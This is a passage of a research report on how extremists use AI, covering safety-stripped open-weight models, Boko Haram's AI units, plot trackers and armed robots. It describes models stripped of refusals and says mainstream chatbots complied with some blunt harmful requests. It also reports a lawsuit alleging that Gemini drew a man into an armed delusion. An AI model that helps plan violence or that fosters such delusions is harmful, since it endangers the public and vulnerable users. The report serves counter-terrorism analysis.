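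Smaller chatbots need even less work. MEMRI, an organisation that monitors extremist media, has found several that imitate Hitler and promote his ideas, according to The Algemeiner's *Neo-Nazis Deploy AI Apps as New Creative Weapons Against Jews* (2025). Neves describes sovereign citizens promoting a chatbot that offers them legal advice. It presumably supports their legal theories, which it can do without having its safety training removed.

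### Recommendations and announcements

Rinaldo Nazzaro founded The Base, a neo-Nazi group that Canada lists as a terrorist organisation. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* reports that he recommended a particular model to his followers in case they needed unrestricted information. He noted that it would answer questions about crime, then told them, apparently as a joke, not to use it for that. He did not build anything himself, his posts got little engagement, and 404 Media saw no evidence of what neo-Nazis were generating with the model, if anything. His recommendation is only talk, but it matters slightly more than most talk because a leader has some power to make a tool acceptable.

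The most ambitious plan so far is FuehrerLLM, a project to build a language model devoted to Nazi ideology. Sarah Womer, an analyst of public sources, described it in February 2026. According to Small Wars Journal's *FuehrerLLM* (2026), the project's promoters combined the model with a game and plans for cryptocurrency funding, and sought recruits in the United States, Germany and Argentina. An account on X claimed to be run by the model.

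Small Wars Journal treats the project as a warning sign and compares its structure to Islamic State's online operations. That comparison overstates the project. Islamic State had thousands of supporters producing and spreading its material, while the evidence for FuehrerLLM consists of announcements and one account, with no sign of users. Anyone can run an X account with an ordinary chatbot and claim that it uses a different model. Unless better evidence appears, FuehrerLLM should be classed as talk, perhaps with some trial use by its makers.

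Jihadist supporters have also shown interest, but mostly in models whose safeguards other people have already removed. The Islamic State supporters whom Neves's team monitored were asking for advice on "dark" models, a common name for AI without safeguards. Michigan Public, citing the Counter Extremism Project, reported that one person in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used such a model to research the explosives needed to destroy a well-known American building. If the claim is true, the person tried the model on a serious task, but people in such chat rooms have strong reasons to exaggerate.

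MEMRI has also found white supremacists and anti-government extremists discussing models with their safety training removed. MEMRI researcher Simon Purdue told JNS that the extremists were considering how such models could advance their activism "further in the future". Three years after the experiments on 4chan, most of the public evidence on these models in fringe communities is still about discussion and brief trials. Private use could be much more common.

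### Extremist objections to AI

Many on the far right distrust AI. Koblentz-Stenzler found a widespread belief that developers had biased ChatGPT against conservatives, and users shared their own tests to prove it. Others believed that Jews controlled AI companies and were holding the technology back.

Much of this thinking goes back to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on social media in 2016. Users from 4chan fed it offensive material, it began to repeat Holocaust denial and slurs, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The far right concluded that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist unless somebody prevents it, a belief it calls Tay's Law. The episode is poor evidence for this because the users had deliberately taught Tay what to write.

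People who believe in Tay's Law have reason to avoid mainstream chatbots and to want one without restrictions. A safety-stripped model may still disappoint them, because removing a model's refusals does not change the opinions it learned to express in training. Sokhansanj tested 20 stripped models and five ordinary ones on 50 harmful requests. Stripping made the least difference to requests for biased or stereotyped material, and the stripped models were much less likely to comply with those than with other kinds of request. Training a model on racist text, or writing it a character as Gab apparently did, would be a more effective way to produce a racist companion.

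Neo-Nazis ran into a similar problem with an ordinary open-weight model in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention. MEMRI's *Neo-Nazis, White Supremacists React To Success Of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2025) found that prominent figures praised it, others feared that it would steal their data, and some complained that its answers were not antisemitic. Running the model on their own computers would keep their data from the company, but it would not make the answers antisemitic.

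Jihadists seem more concerned about surveillance. Neves describes channels devoted to teaching supporters about AI, with serialised lessons on encryption, data safety and coping with AI-enabled monitoring. This concern is a clearer reason to use downloaded models than the far right's complaints are, because nobody else sees what a user types into them.

### Close to an ideal tool?

Some counter-terrorism specialists argue that a safety-stripped model on a private computer comes close to an ideal technology for terrorists. They agree with sceptics that terrorists prefer cheap and simple tools to advanced ones, but say that such a model is now cheap and simple too. It needs no account, keeps no logs that a company can read, and has no provider who could cut the user off. This claim can be roughly checked against the two lists of traits introduced earlier.

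| Trait | How a safety-stripped model scores |
|---|---|
| Accessible | High. The files are public and free. |
| Cheap | High for small models, low for the largest. |
| Simple to use | High if somebody has packaged the model for easy installation. |
| Concealable | Very high. It works without an internet connection. |
| Multi-purpose | Very high. |
| Customisable | High, though customising takes more skill than using. |
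| Reliable | Mixed. It answers confidently whether or not it is right. |
| Safe for the user | High for avoiding detection, low for anyone who follows wrong advice about explosives. |
| Destructive | None by itself. |

These models score very well on availability, and few of the older technologies would do as well. The case is much weaker in the last three rows, which concern what the tool achieves. Clarke and Newman drew up their list for weapons, but a model gives advice, and the person receiving it still has to find materials, practise and go through with an attack. The lists also don't compare a tool with its alternatives, which was a weakness with cryptocurrency too. Here the alternative is an ordinary chatbot, which nearly everyone already has.

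Hardware limits what most people can run. In Sokhansanj's data, the most common model stripped of safety training had about eight billion weights and took up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a mid-range gaming graphics card. Compressed versions of models that size can run on some phones. But small models contain less knowledge and are worse at reasoning, and the largest open-weight models are still too large to run on home computers.

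An extremist can get around the hardware problem by paying somebody else to run the model. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a stripped model and sells access to it. Such services were uncommon in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one stripped model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models. Customers also lose much of the secrecy that made a stripped model attractive, because they need an account and must pay a company that may keep records.

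Stripping safety training from a model seems to reduce its quality only modestly, at least in smaller models. In Sokhansanj's test, about 3 per cent of the stripped models' answers were errors or nonsense, while the ordinary models produced none. However, he measured whether a model complied, not whether its answer was correct. A model that complies with a dangerous request may give a wrong explanation, and a user with no training can't tell. This hardly matters for most propaganda, but it matters a great deal for anything involving chemistry.

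Stripping a model of its safety training also helps the user less than one might expect. The stripped models complied with 80 per cent of the harmful requests on average. The ordinary models complied with 19 per cent, and one of them with 39 per cent, even though the requests were mostly blunt and not designed to trick them. Since people can often coax a mainstream chatbot into answering, many will never need a stripped model.

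Hosted models are also more convenient. They are usually more capable, they run on any phone, and someone else maintains them. The sovereign citizens who split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions could have used models stripped of safety training for free. Most known plots involving AI have also featured hosted chatbots, though this is partly because private use is hard to detect.

A model with its safety training removed is therefore most attractive to the fairly small group of people who have a question that mainstream chatbots reliably refuse to answer, fear being watched, and have enough skill to judge the answer. Some members of the Com, with their hacking experience, fit this description better than most extremists do.

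The group could grow even if the models didn't improve, provided installation became even easier. 10a Labs found 110 applications that connect to a popular messaging app, and some of them let people chat with a model stripped of its safety training as they would with a friend. A fifteen-year-old with a phone could use one of these bots without downloading a model or owning a graphics card, though whoever runs the bot could read everything he asked.

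## AI in attack plots and armed groups

Extremists have talked a lot about models with their safeguards removed, but most documented cases of AI helping with violence involve ordinary chatbots run by large companies. The best evidence comes from former members of one armed group in Nigeria. Several collections of plots and attacks, mostly in Europe and North America, add less detailed evidence about individuals.

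Much of the research on extremists and AI concerns propaganda, so it is of little use for understanding attacks. Even in propaganda, AI's effect seems small so far. GNET found that the AI-generated news presenter used by Islamic State's Afghan branch in 2024 did not become an established method, and that extremists still made most of their material with older tools. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) add in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that everyone else can now produce more content too, so extremists must compete harder for attention.

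### Boko Haram's AI units

Boko Haram has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to Islamic State's global network, and JAS, which does not. The conflict around them has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. On 10 July 2026 Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study of how both factions use AI, based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria. She told France 24, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and that people still needed a lot of trust before they would talk.

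Sources disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 puts the most recent in mid-2025, while Juelich has written of interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. Her account is probably the most reliable, though she may have meant only some of the 57. Most of the AI use her interviewees described happened in 2024, so it involved much weaker models than those available now.

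Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives came to their camps several times between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use AI. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, one session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory. A former member quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* remembered the trainers projecting the tools onto a big screen. The trainers, some of whom were linked to Islamic State, supplied laptops, set up accounts and gave further help afterwards. Former JAS members said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

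Both factions then created AI units. ASIS International reports that each had five to 20 people. They worked behind the front line, where they asked the chatbots questions, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command and trained other commanders. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria.

Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools directly because, according to Small Wars Journal, leaders restricted access to keep oversight. Fighters passed questions to a commander or a member of the AI unit, who asked the chatbot and sent back the answer. The arrangement resembles the office Islamic State built around its drones, and it requires the organisational capital that Horowitz thought groups needed to adopt an innovation. A fringe online community could share a subscription, but it would struggle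 to make its members send their questions through designated people.

### What the interviewees said AI improved

The former members described using AI at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, it helped them identify captured military equipment, fix weapons and refine explosive devices. During an attack, they used it for advice on changing tactics, and afterwards it helped them work out what had gone wrong. They also used it for logistics and to keep their activities secret.

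Interviewees said AI had helped make their bombs more powerful and had led to some devices that put fewer of their own people at risk. Some said it had also helped them build better armed drones. One former fighter told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60 of them. He said the group had learned with AI's help that sending 20 sometimes made more sense.

In the best-known story, which Ingram retells in *The Handler Was the App*, fighters on motorcycles had been getting trapped and killed in the trenches around Nigerian military bases. A commander saw a motorcycle jump a bridge in a film and asked a chatbot how his men could do something similar. Mechanics adjusted the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches and jumped them until they stopped falling in. They then took the base. The chatbot may have saved the group some experimenting, but the idea came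 from a film, and the mechanics and riders did most of the preparation.

The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities. According to HSToday, it also does not claim that AI made possible any attack that could not otherwise have happened. Ingram, a former American counter-terrorism official, points out that the evidence is testimony, unsupported by server logs or forensic examination. The study's report does make one larger claim, quoted by ASIS International, that several simultaneous improvements allowed complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, that no single improvement would have allowed.

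That claim is hard to assess because ISWAP was also getting human help. Trainers from Islamic State arrived at about the time of ISWAP's first documented armed drone strike, so any improvement in its drones could be due to the trainers, the chatbots or both. The claims about bombs are also hard to assess, because the group already had years of experience making them. Comparing its losses in assaults or the casualties from its bombs before and after it began using chatbots might help, but only if researchers could also account for the trainers.

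The interviewees give stronger evidence about the units than about what the units achieved. A former commander can know that his faction had an AI team, who was on it and who paid for the accounts, but not what would have happened without it. Ordinary fighters received only the unit's advice and may have credited the chatbot with a commander's own ideas. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, gave the broad picture some outside support, telling France 24 that the interviews backed up what his own research had begun to find.

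Some former members also said they were open to using weapons that cause mass casualties, although the group has so far used AI for conventional ones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that groups with close ties to local people have a reason to avoid indiscriminate killing, because they depend on those people for recruits and resources. A group that was willing anyway would still face material and organisational barriers to such an attack.

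Boko Haram adopted chatbots much faster than it adopted drones. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and ISWAP's training began in about 2023, so the lag was probably about a year. Its first documented armed drone strike came more than a decade after hobbyists could buy quadcopters. A chatbot needs no supply route or test flights, and once Islamic State had people who could teach chatbot use, they could train a whole faction in one visit.

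Limited internet access apparently did not prevent this. Glazzard and colleagues expect terrorists' use of AI to be uneven, partly because only 13 per cent of people in Chad were online in 2025. But an armed group needs only a few internet connections if a small unit asks the questions for everyone.

### Plots by individuals and small cells

In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning an ideologically motivated attack on a school, and alleged that he had used AI in the planning. The case opens *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), a paper from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. The paper counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part.

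ICCT's two figures have slightly different definitions. It counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots within a set period and region, while twelve is the number of violent plots in the analysis. The additional case could therefore be older or have a less clearly extremist motive.

*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) reports more than 30 cases in which people used AI as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog supported by the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate.

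The difference is partly one of scope. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) explains that the tracker includes mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, and is not limited to ICCT's region and period. A narrow definition might exclude the 2025 school stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, which a broad one would include. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* lists the stabbing among attacks whose perpetrators may have used AI to plan. But the boy wrote in his manifesto that he wanted to do something significant and exciting, and Cook (2026), in *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11*, reports that an EU document gave no political motive.

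The 70 deaths linked to AI include any in which the killer used a chatbot in preparing the attack, whether or not the chatbot made any difference. A few mass killings could account for most of the total.

A third collection, *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025), covers 2025 alone and reports a notable rise in cases where extremists used AI to plan, research or prepare attacks. This probably reflects a real increase, but some of it was to be expected, because ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than any earlier consumer application and people planning attacks use popular products like everyone else. Police have also become more likely to look for chatbot conversations and mention them in public.

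The collections almost certainly overlap, so adding their totals would count some cases twice. Known AI use still appears to be unusual. ICCT listed a dozen such plots across two continents over almost 22 months, whereas the EU alone recorded 45 attacks in 2025. The true number of plots involving AI must be higher, because evidence from arrests and trials comes late.

### Hosted models or local ones?

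| Source | What is counted | Total | Hosted | Run locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juelich | AI tools named by former Boko Haram members | 6 | 6 | None reported |
| ICCT | Plots in Europe and North America since 2025 | 11 or 12 | Not established | Not established |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Public cases of terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence | More than 30 | Not published | Not published |

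The tools in Juelich's study were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The last two are built on open-weight models, but Boko Haram used them through accounts on the companies' systems. Although the group had laptops, money and foreign technical support, it relied on services whose owners could in principle see its requests. The services sometimes refused those requests, but former members described the refusals as manageable. AI companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since 2024.

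The two case collections are less clear because ICCT's "chatbots" and the tracker's "tools" cover both kinds of model. Individual cases are more helpful. Digital Public Square describes a shooter who allegedly used ChatGPT to plan an attack, and reports that OpenAI did not contact local police even though its safety team had recommended it. In an older case, Jaswant Singh Chail discussed his plan to kill the Queen with a companion app chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. Police arrested him at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021.

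No case described in these sources is known to have involved an open-weight model running on the plotter's own computer. This absence is more significant because Hadley cites no plot that used a safety-stripped model, even though he considers such models the most worrying part of the problem and has a tracker of more than 30 cases to draw on.

Some plotters may have used AI models on their own computers without being noticed, since no company could see that use and report it. After an arrest, however, investigators can search the suspect's computer, and a model file of several gigabytes is hard to miss. If local models were common among people arrested for plots, some evidence of it would probably have reached a courtroom by now. The absence of such evidence suggests that these models are uncommon among arrested plotters, but it is weaker evidence about plotters whom police haven't caught.

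### What plotters use AI for

Broekaert and Webber identify three types of AI use by plotters in their 2025 cases: learning about subjects ranging from avoiding detection to explosives, making pictures to visualise an attack, and refining tactics through conversation. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, adds that individuals have used chatbots to write attack fantasies and manifestos.

These uses differ in how much they contribute to violence. A picture of a planned attack gives the plotter no practical help, though it may strengthen his commitment or give police evidence of his intent. A correct answer to a question about explosives can contribute much more. It is harder to judge how much a conversation with a chatbot contributes. A search engine can return the same facts, but a chatbot can also point out gaps in a plan and answer follow-up questions.

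Boko Haram's questions were more practical because it already had weapons, fighters and enemies. It could test a chatbot's advice in its next attack, then report the results to it. A lone plotter usually gets one attempt, so AI errors are more serious for him and he is less likely to find them beforehand.

Using AI to research targets gets little attention, although it may be one of the most useful applications for terrorists. Glazzard and colleagues cite a review of 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one of which discussed the benefits of easier access to information, and only in passing. They think AI makes researching targets more efficient, but note that terrorists have been able to do this online for years.

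### How skills pass from cybercriminals to nihilistic networks

Boko Haram learned from trainers sent through a chain of command. In the Com, skills spread through hackers, whom Neves also found in nihilistic networks. These hackers already know techniques from fraud or account theft when they take part in extortion or violence, so the skills can spread without anyone changing ideology or traveling to a camp.

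Members without such skills can buy the AI-assisted tools for harassment and extortion that Neves's team saw for sale, and can use them without understanding how they work. The seller earns money and perhaps some of the status that members of these communities want.

This route could reach many people. In June and July 2026, police from nine European countries found about 4,340 web addresses linked to the Com. This suggests that a tool could be advertised in many places and would be hard to remove from all of them, although the figure isn't a count of groups or members.

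The evidence for the transfer consists mainly of overlapping membership and advertisements. An advertisement does not prove that a tool works or that anyone bought it. The cybercriminals may also have fairly little to pass on. Glazzard and colleagues report that cybercriminals' adoption of generative AI had not significantly disrupted the cybercrime ecosystem by May 2026.

The skills most likely to transfer are those that nihilistic networks already use against victims online, such as impersonation, harassment and blackmail. AI could let one extortionist pursue more children at once, which would be a serious harm even if nobody called it terrorism. It would help much less with Offline Com's arson and stabbings, which require almost no technology. Hacking experience doesn't help someone make a bomb, although it could help them recognise when a chatbot's answer about software is wrong.

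### Efficiency or new capability?

Glazzard and colleagues make the fullest case that the threat is overstated. They accept that terrorists use generative AI and will use it more, but argue that it makes existing activities faster and easier without significantly improving what terrorists can do in an attack. Chatbots still make things up, and chemical and biological weapons still require great skill. GNET reached a similar conclusion from the few public cases it examined, none of which showed AI supplying a capability that would have been hard to get another way.

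Parts of this argument have not held up well. Glazzard and colleagues cited the terrorism researcher Thomas Hegghammer, who had observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and thought they had no operational need for it. But according to Juelich's study, which appeared about two months later, at least one jihadist movement, Boko Haram, evidently did see a need and built teams to meet it. The related view that terrorists' use of AI is still ad hoc and experimental no longer fits Boko Haram, although it still fairly describes most individual plotters.

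The claim about capability has held up better. Neither the Nigerian interviews nor the case collections show that any attack happened only because of AI. Sending 20 fighters instead of 200 is ordinary guerrilla practice, and an experienced commander or a military manual could have given the same advice. The group's bomb-makers and drone pilots could also learn from visiting specialists.

People who argue that AI makes terrorist groups more capable often go further than their evidence. Heath writes that recent research shows AI to be a force multiplier for these groups, but the main field study behind that idea did not measure the effect. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) quotes a prediction that AI's greatest benefit to jihadists may be finding unknown weaknesses in security and infrastructure. That would be a new capability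 for most of them, but so far it is only a prediction.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, because a group that works faster can do more in the same time, which counts as uplift. Hadley agrees with nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning but argues that small amounts of help add up over a long exchange, which fits CSIS's forecast of a cumulative effect. But small gains don't always add up. An attacker who gets better advice on choosing a target is no closer to success if he still can't make a working weapon.

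A chatbot mostly saves time for Boko Haram, whose commanders, engineers and foreign trainers could do the work anyway, but a lone attacker may have no other adviser. Ingram, citing CSIS, notes that amateurs often fail because they are stressed, lack money or have nobody they can trust, and advice does not remove those problems.

Encouragement may be the more important difference. Islamic State's online coaches provided it too, but each could deal with only a limited number of people. Hadley suggests that even a chatbot that refuses to provide instructions can weaken a person's doubts or make him feel that somebody takes his plan seriously. Glazzard and colleagues reply that radicalisation is a messy human process and that nobody has shown how to automate it. Chail's conversations with his chatbot are consistent with Hadley's suggestion, but they cannot show what he would have done without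 them.

An American lawsuit may produce better evidence. In March 2026, the father of a Florida man sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had drawn his son into a delusion and sent him, armed, to intercept a truck near Miami airport in September 2025. No truck came, and the man killed himself three days later. Google says that Gemini identified itself as an AI and repeatedly directed him to a crisis line. The man had no known ideology or extremist contacts, so this is not a case of extremist adoption. If the court accepts the father's account, however, it would be hard to argue that the chatbot only saved a plotter time, because there was no plot before the conversations began.

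## Ground robots, humanoids and autonomy

A chatbot can advise or encourage an attacker, while a capable robot could do some of the physical work of an attack. Forecasts about terrorism have featured such machines for years, but actual cases are rare. Armed groups in Iraq and Syria built remote-controlled guns and worked on remote-controlled vehicles. Researchers have not documented a case in which a fringe community or a lone attacker used a legged robot, a humanoid or a weapon that chose its own target.

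### Remote-controlled guns and vehicles

Syrian rebels were early builders of remote-controlled guns. *Terrorist and Insurgent Teleoperated Sniper Rifles and Machine Guns* (Bunker, 2016) reports that the Free Syrian Army, a loose alliance of rebel groups, led in improvising these weapons for most of 2013. Other rebels, Islamic State and al-Qaeda's affiliates soon followed, and by early 2016 Iraqi soldiers had developed their own. This chronology relies on material still available on social media, so it may partly reflect which groups tended to film their weapons.

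*The Islamic State's Remote Control Guns* counts at least 11 remote-controlled guns held by the Islamic State over almost four years. The first confirmed one, near the Iraqi city of Kirkuk in May 2015, was a sniper rifle that a fighter aimed through a camera. Nearly a year later, a Kurdish commander described an almost identical gun, west of the city, whose operator had sat in a nearby bunker.

Eleven guns is very few for an organisation that carried out at least 60 drone bombings a month at its peak. The comparison is rough, since one gun can fire many times and some guns never appeared on film. But Islamic State had the same territory, workshops and engineers for both projects, so a lack of organisation can't explain why only the drones came into wide use. The machines themselves are the more likely reason.

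The evidence on vehicles is thinner. In January 2016 Sky News broadcast footage that appeared to show Islamic State engineers in Raqqa working on remote-controlled car bombs. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) stated that the group's operatives had asked AI for help designing remote-controlled vehicles to deliver bombs. The opinion article does not identify the operatives or say whether they built anything, so the case counts as talk or an early trial.

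Remote control has worked better at sea. In January 2017 the Houthis hit a Saudi frigate with an explosive boat that the US Navy said was unmanned. The Houthis had Iran's help, and a boat on open water has fewer obstacles to get around than a robot on land.

The closest case in the West is that of four jihadist sympathisers from Luton who were jailed in 2013. They had discussed sending a toy car with a bomb under the gate of an army reserve centre, but never did so.

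### Why ground robots spread less than drones

A small drone gives an armed group a new capability because it can fly over walls and trenches, show a commander what is behind them, and film the attack for propaganda. An uncrewed ground vehicle mostly goes where a person or a car could already go, and usually less reliably. Rubble or a closed door can stop it, its camera is close to the ground, and buildings block its radio signal.

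Repair is another difficulty. Islamic State could replace a lost quadcopter by buying the same model, but its ground machines were homemade, so fixing one required someone who understood how it was built. There was also no consumer market to improve these machines each year.

The strongest alternative to a ground robot is a human driver. Islamic State had many volunteers willing to die in vehicle bombs, and a driver can steer around an obstacle without a radio link. A group that wanted to keep its members alive, such as the Provisional IRA, would have more use for a remote vehicle. A lone attacker who expects to die or be arrested may gain little from operating at a distance.

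Even drones compete with ordinary vehicles as a way to deliver explosives. Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek (2022) point out in *Swarming Terror* that affordable commercial drones carry a few pounds at most, and ask why a terrorist would not simply load a rented truck with explosives. A ground robot can carry more than a small drone, but far less than a truck.

Forecasters expected ground robots to spread sooner. Statewatch's *UK should prepare for use of drones in terrorist attacks, says thinktank* quotes a 2016 report that considered aerial drones the greatest risk but warned that ground and marine vehicles were "opening up new avenues for hostile groups". Almost eleven years later, the report looks right about aircraft and the Houthis' boats, but little has happened on land.

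Europol's Innovation Lab addressed the subject again in December 2025. Riehle (2026), in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*, summarises its finding that organised crime began using unmanned systems in all domains (in the air, on the ground and under water) in 2022. However, the current misuse that van der Hoeven describes in *Europol Warns* consists of drones used for smuggling, reconnaissance and interfering with security operations, and ground robots appear only in future scenarios. Smugglers also have a better reason than terrorists to invest in such machines, because a vehicle that survives one trip can earn money on the next.

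### The civilian market

Ground robots now have a consumer market, which they lacked in 2016. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, advertised a four-legged robot from $1,600 in 2023, a humanoid from $16,000 in 2024 and a smaller humanoid from $5,900 in 2025. The smaller humanoid weighs about 25 kilograms and runs for roughly an hour on a charge. These machines walk, run and recover their balance well, but the basic humanoids come without working fingers, so they can do little besides move around.

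The company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for a $20,000 humanoid that does household chores. If the robot doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can let a company employee steer it remotely. If a buyer relied on this help to misuse the robot, the employee could see what they were doing, much as a company that hosts a chatbot can see what its users ask.

The software is easier to obtain than the hardware. Free autopilot programs, which hobbyists and universities have developed for well over a decade, can reliably keep an aircraft, boat or wheeled vehicle on a route between points on a map. Following a route is much simpler than deciding what to do on arrival.

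Newer models, built for that harder problem, take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce the movements of a robot's arms. Developers train them on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. In 2024 a group of mostly American researchers released one with seven billion weights, trained on about 970,000 such recordings. Anyone can download it, as with an open-weight language model.

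A robot-control model, unlike a language model, may not work when someone runs it. If the robot's arms or cameras differ from those the model was trained on, the model usually needs new recordings and further training. When the American company Physical Intelligence released its first model in early 2025, it warned that attempts to adapt the model to other robots would not always succeed. By that November, the company reported that a newer model could make espresso for most of a day, after practice on the task in which people corrected its mistakes. Such results show that a robot can become reliable at one job in one kind of place after experts have worked on it.

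Europol's assessment of police robots is similar. Riehle lists limited autonomy, narrow specialisation and short battery life among their shortcomings. A teenager without a police force's budget and technicians is unlikely to get more out of the same equipment.

### Thresholds that would change the threat

Cheaper robots would matter most if they also removed a reason extremists need skilled people. Four abilities would do this, and armies are well ahead of everyone else in most of them.

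| Ability | Armies | Armed groups | Lone actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working without a radio link | Yes, in large numbers | Yes, against fixed targets and with a state's help | No documented attack |
| Recognising a target | Yes, for military equipment | No documented case | No documented case |
| One person supervising many machines | Yes, for small numbers of drones | No documented case | No documented case |
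| Physical tasks without expert set-up | No clear evidence | No documented case | No documented case |

#### Working without a radio link

*Moving Targets* reports that Islamic State's drones did little serious damage and that American jamming largely countered them. Jamming would be much less useful against a drone that needed no radio link.

The simplest way to make a drone autonomous is to give it a destination before it takes off. *On the Horizon*, a study published in March 2025, describes how Russia's Iranian-designed attack drones follow a preset route and dive on a set of coordinates. They can hit a building but can't look for a new target or follow a moving one. The Houthis have drones from the same family, so at least one armed group has had this ability for years, with Iran's help.

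Moving targets are harder to hit. Some Ukrainian drones can use their cameras to keep flying towards a target after jamming cuts off the pilot, and by late 2024 thousands of drones were reportedly flying themselves into targets. The Ukrainian and Russian armies have also used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which are hardly affected by jamming but still need a person to fly them.

Armed groups that face jamming have the most to gain from this ability. It would help lone plotters in the West less, because their main obstacle, according to *On the Horizon*, is arming the drone.

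#### Recognising a target

Software that recognises objects in pictures is common in phones and doorbells, and armies already use it in combat. *On the Horizon* describes a Ukrainian quadcopter that can identify 64 types of Russian equipment and attack without a pilot. Another Ukrainian system helps human commanders by scanning video, and spots about 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. Both systems benefit from a narrow task, because tanks of the same type look much alike.

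Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, thinks terrorists could manage with much cruder versions. Terrorists who attack civilians often worry less than armies do about missing, wasting an expensive weapon or hitting the wrong people, so a small open model that can tell people apart by clothing or skin colour might be good enough for them. He expects AI-guided attacks within the next few years, most likely using drones. Fishman led Facebook's counterterrorism work and now sells safety services to AI companies, a commercial interest he declares. He wrote most of the article in late 2024.

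Fishman's point about low standards is persuasive, but it weakens the case for using recognition at all. An attacker who will accept any victim in a crowd doesn't need software to choose one. Recognition helps most when he wants particular victims, and then accuracy matters. Kallenborn and colleagues imagine drones that identify a terrorist's political opponents by their faces, which would be much harder than telling a lorry from a car. The most worrying case in between is an attack on people of one ethnicity or religion, where a racist attacker might tolerate many errors. Fishman gives no example of anyone trying this, and he calls autonomous force "still a work in progress".

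#### One person supervising many machines

Kallenborn and colleagues observe that a terrorist could order 50 drones online but could not fly them all by hand at once. They cite a 2008 estimate that a pilot's performance falls sharply beyond about four aircraft at a time. A group can train more pilots, but coordinating a dozen is difficult for an organisation and nearly impossible for someone working alone. Their longer study, *A Plague of Locusts*, examines the subject through theory and threat assessment.

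Drones in a true swarm coordinate with one another, so one person can supervise the whole group, but people often call any large group of drones a swarm. *On the Horizon* found no true swarms in Ukraine by March 2025. Human pilots coordinated most drones in what specialists call a stack, with some aircraft watching from above while others attacked below. One Ukrainian company had software that reportedly let a single operator control up to seven drones.

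Armies have since adopted more autonomous drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops were regularly using small groups of drones, typically three, that coordinated among themselves which would strike and when. Larger attacks still needed many people. When Ukraine struck Russian airfields with 117 drones that June, President Zelensky said a corresponding number of operators had taken part.

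Armed groups still depend on pilots. An American general recalled 12 Islamic State drones over friendly forces at one point in the battle for Mosul, but nothing suggests that the drones coordinated themselves. The Malian separatists needed 18 pilots for their attack on Gao. Reports that Hayat Tahrir al-Sham used "swarms" in Syria seem to mean only that it sent several drones at once.

*On the Horizon* predicts that terrorist groups will try stacks before swarms, and that a patient group is more likely to save up drones for a single large attack than to sustain a long campaign. A group could do either with existing technology, so waiting for true swarms would be a poor way to judge the danger. Europol's foresight report includes a move to swarms among its scenarios for 2035, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats*.

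#### Physical tasks without expert set-up

A robot that could open an unfamiliar door, climb stairs and handle objects on spoken instructions would replace both an accomplice and a remote operator. It could also do dangerous work that now deters or injures inexperienced plotters. This ability would matter most to a lone attacker, but it is also the furthest from being achieved. The best civilian results still involve specialists and practice, and armies, which have more money and engineers, mostly steer their ground robots by remote control.

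Extremists might also hijack a robot that someone else bought and set up. Futurism reports that Europol's scenarios include criminals taking control of autonomous vehicles, drones and humanoids. Many robots rely on a constant internet connection and cloud software, which gives hackers, including those in the Com, a way in.

Extremist communities may use hijacked robots for blackmail before they use them for violence. Van der Hoeven reports Europol's concern about robots in childcare, education and care for the elderly, where a machine with cameras and microphones spends hours close to vulnerable people. A compromised home robot could supply Extortion Com with images and private information to use against victims, even if it handled objects poorly.

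## Which model capabilities matter

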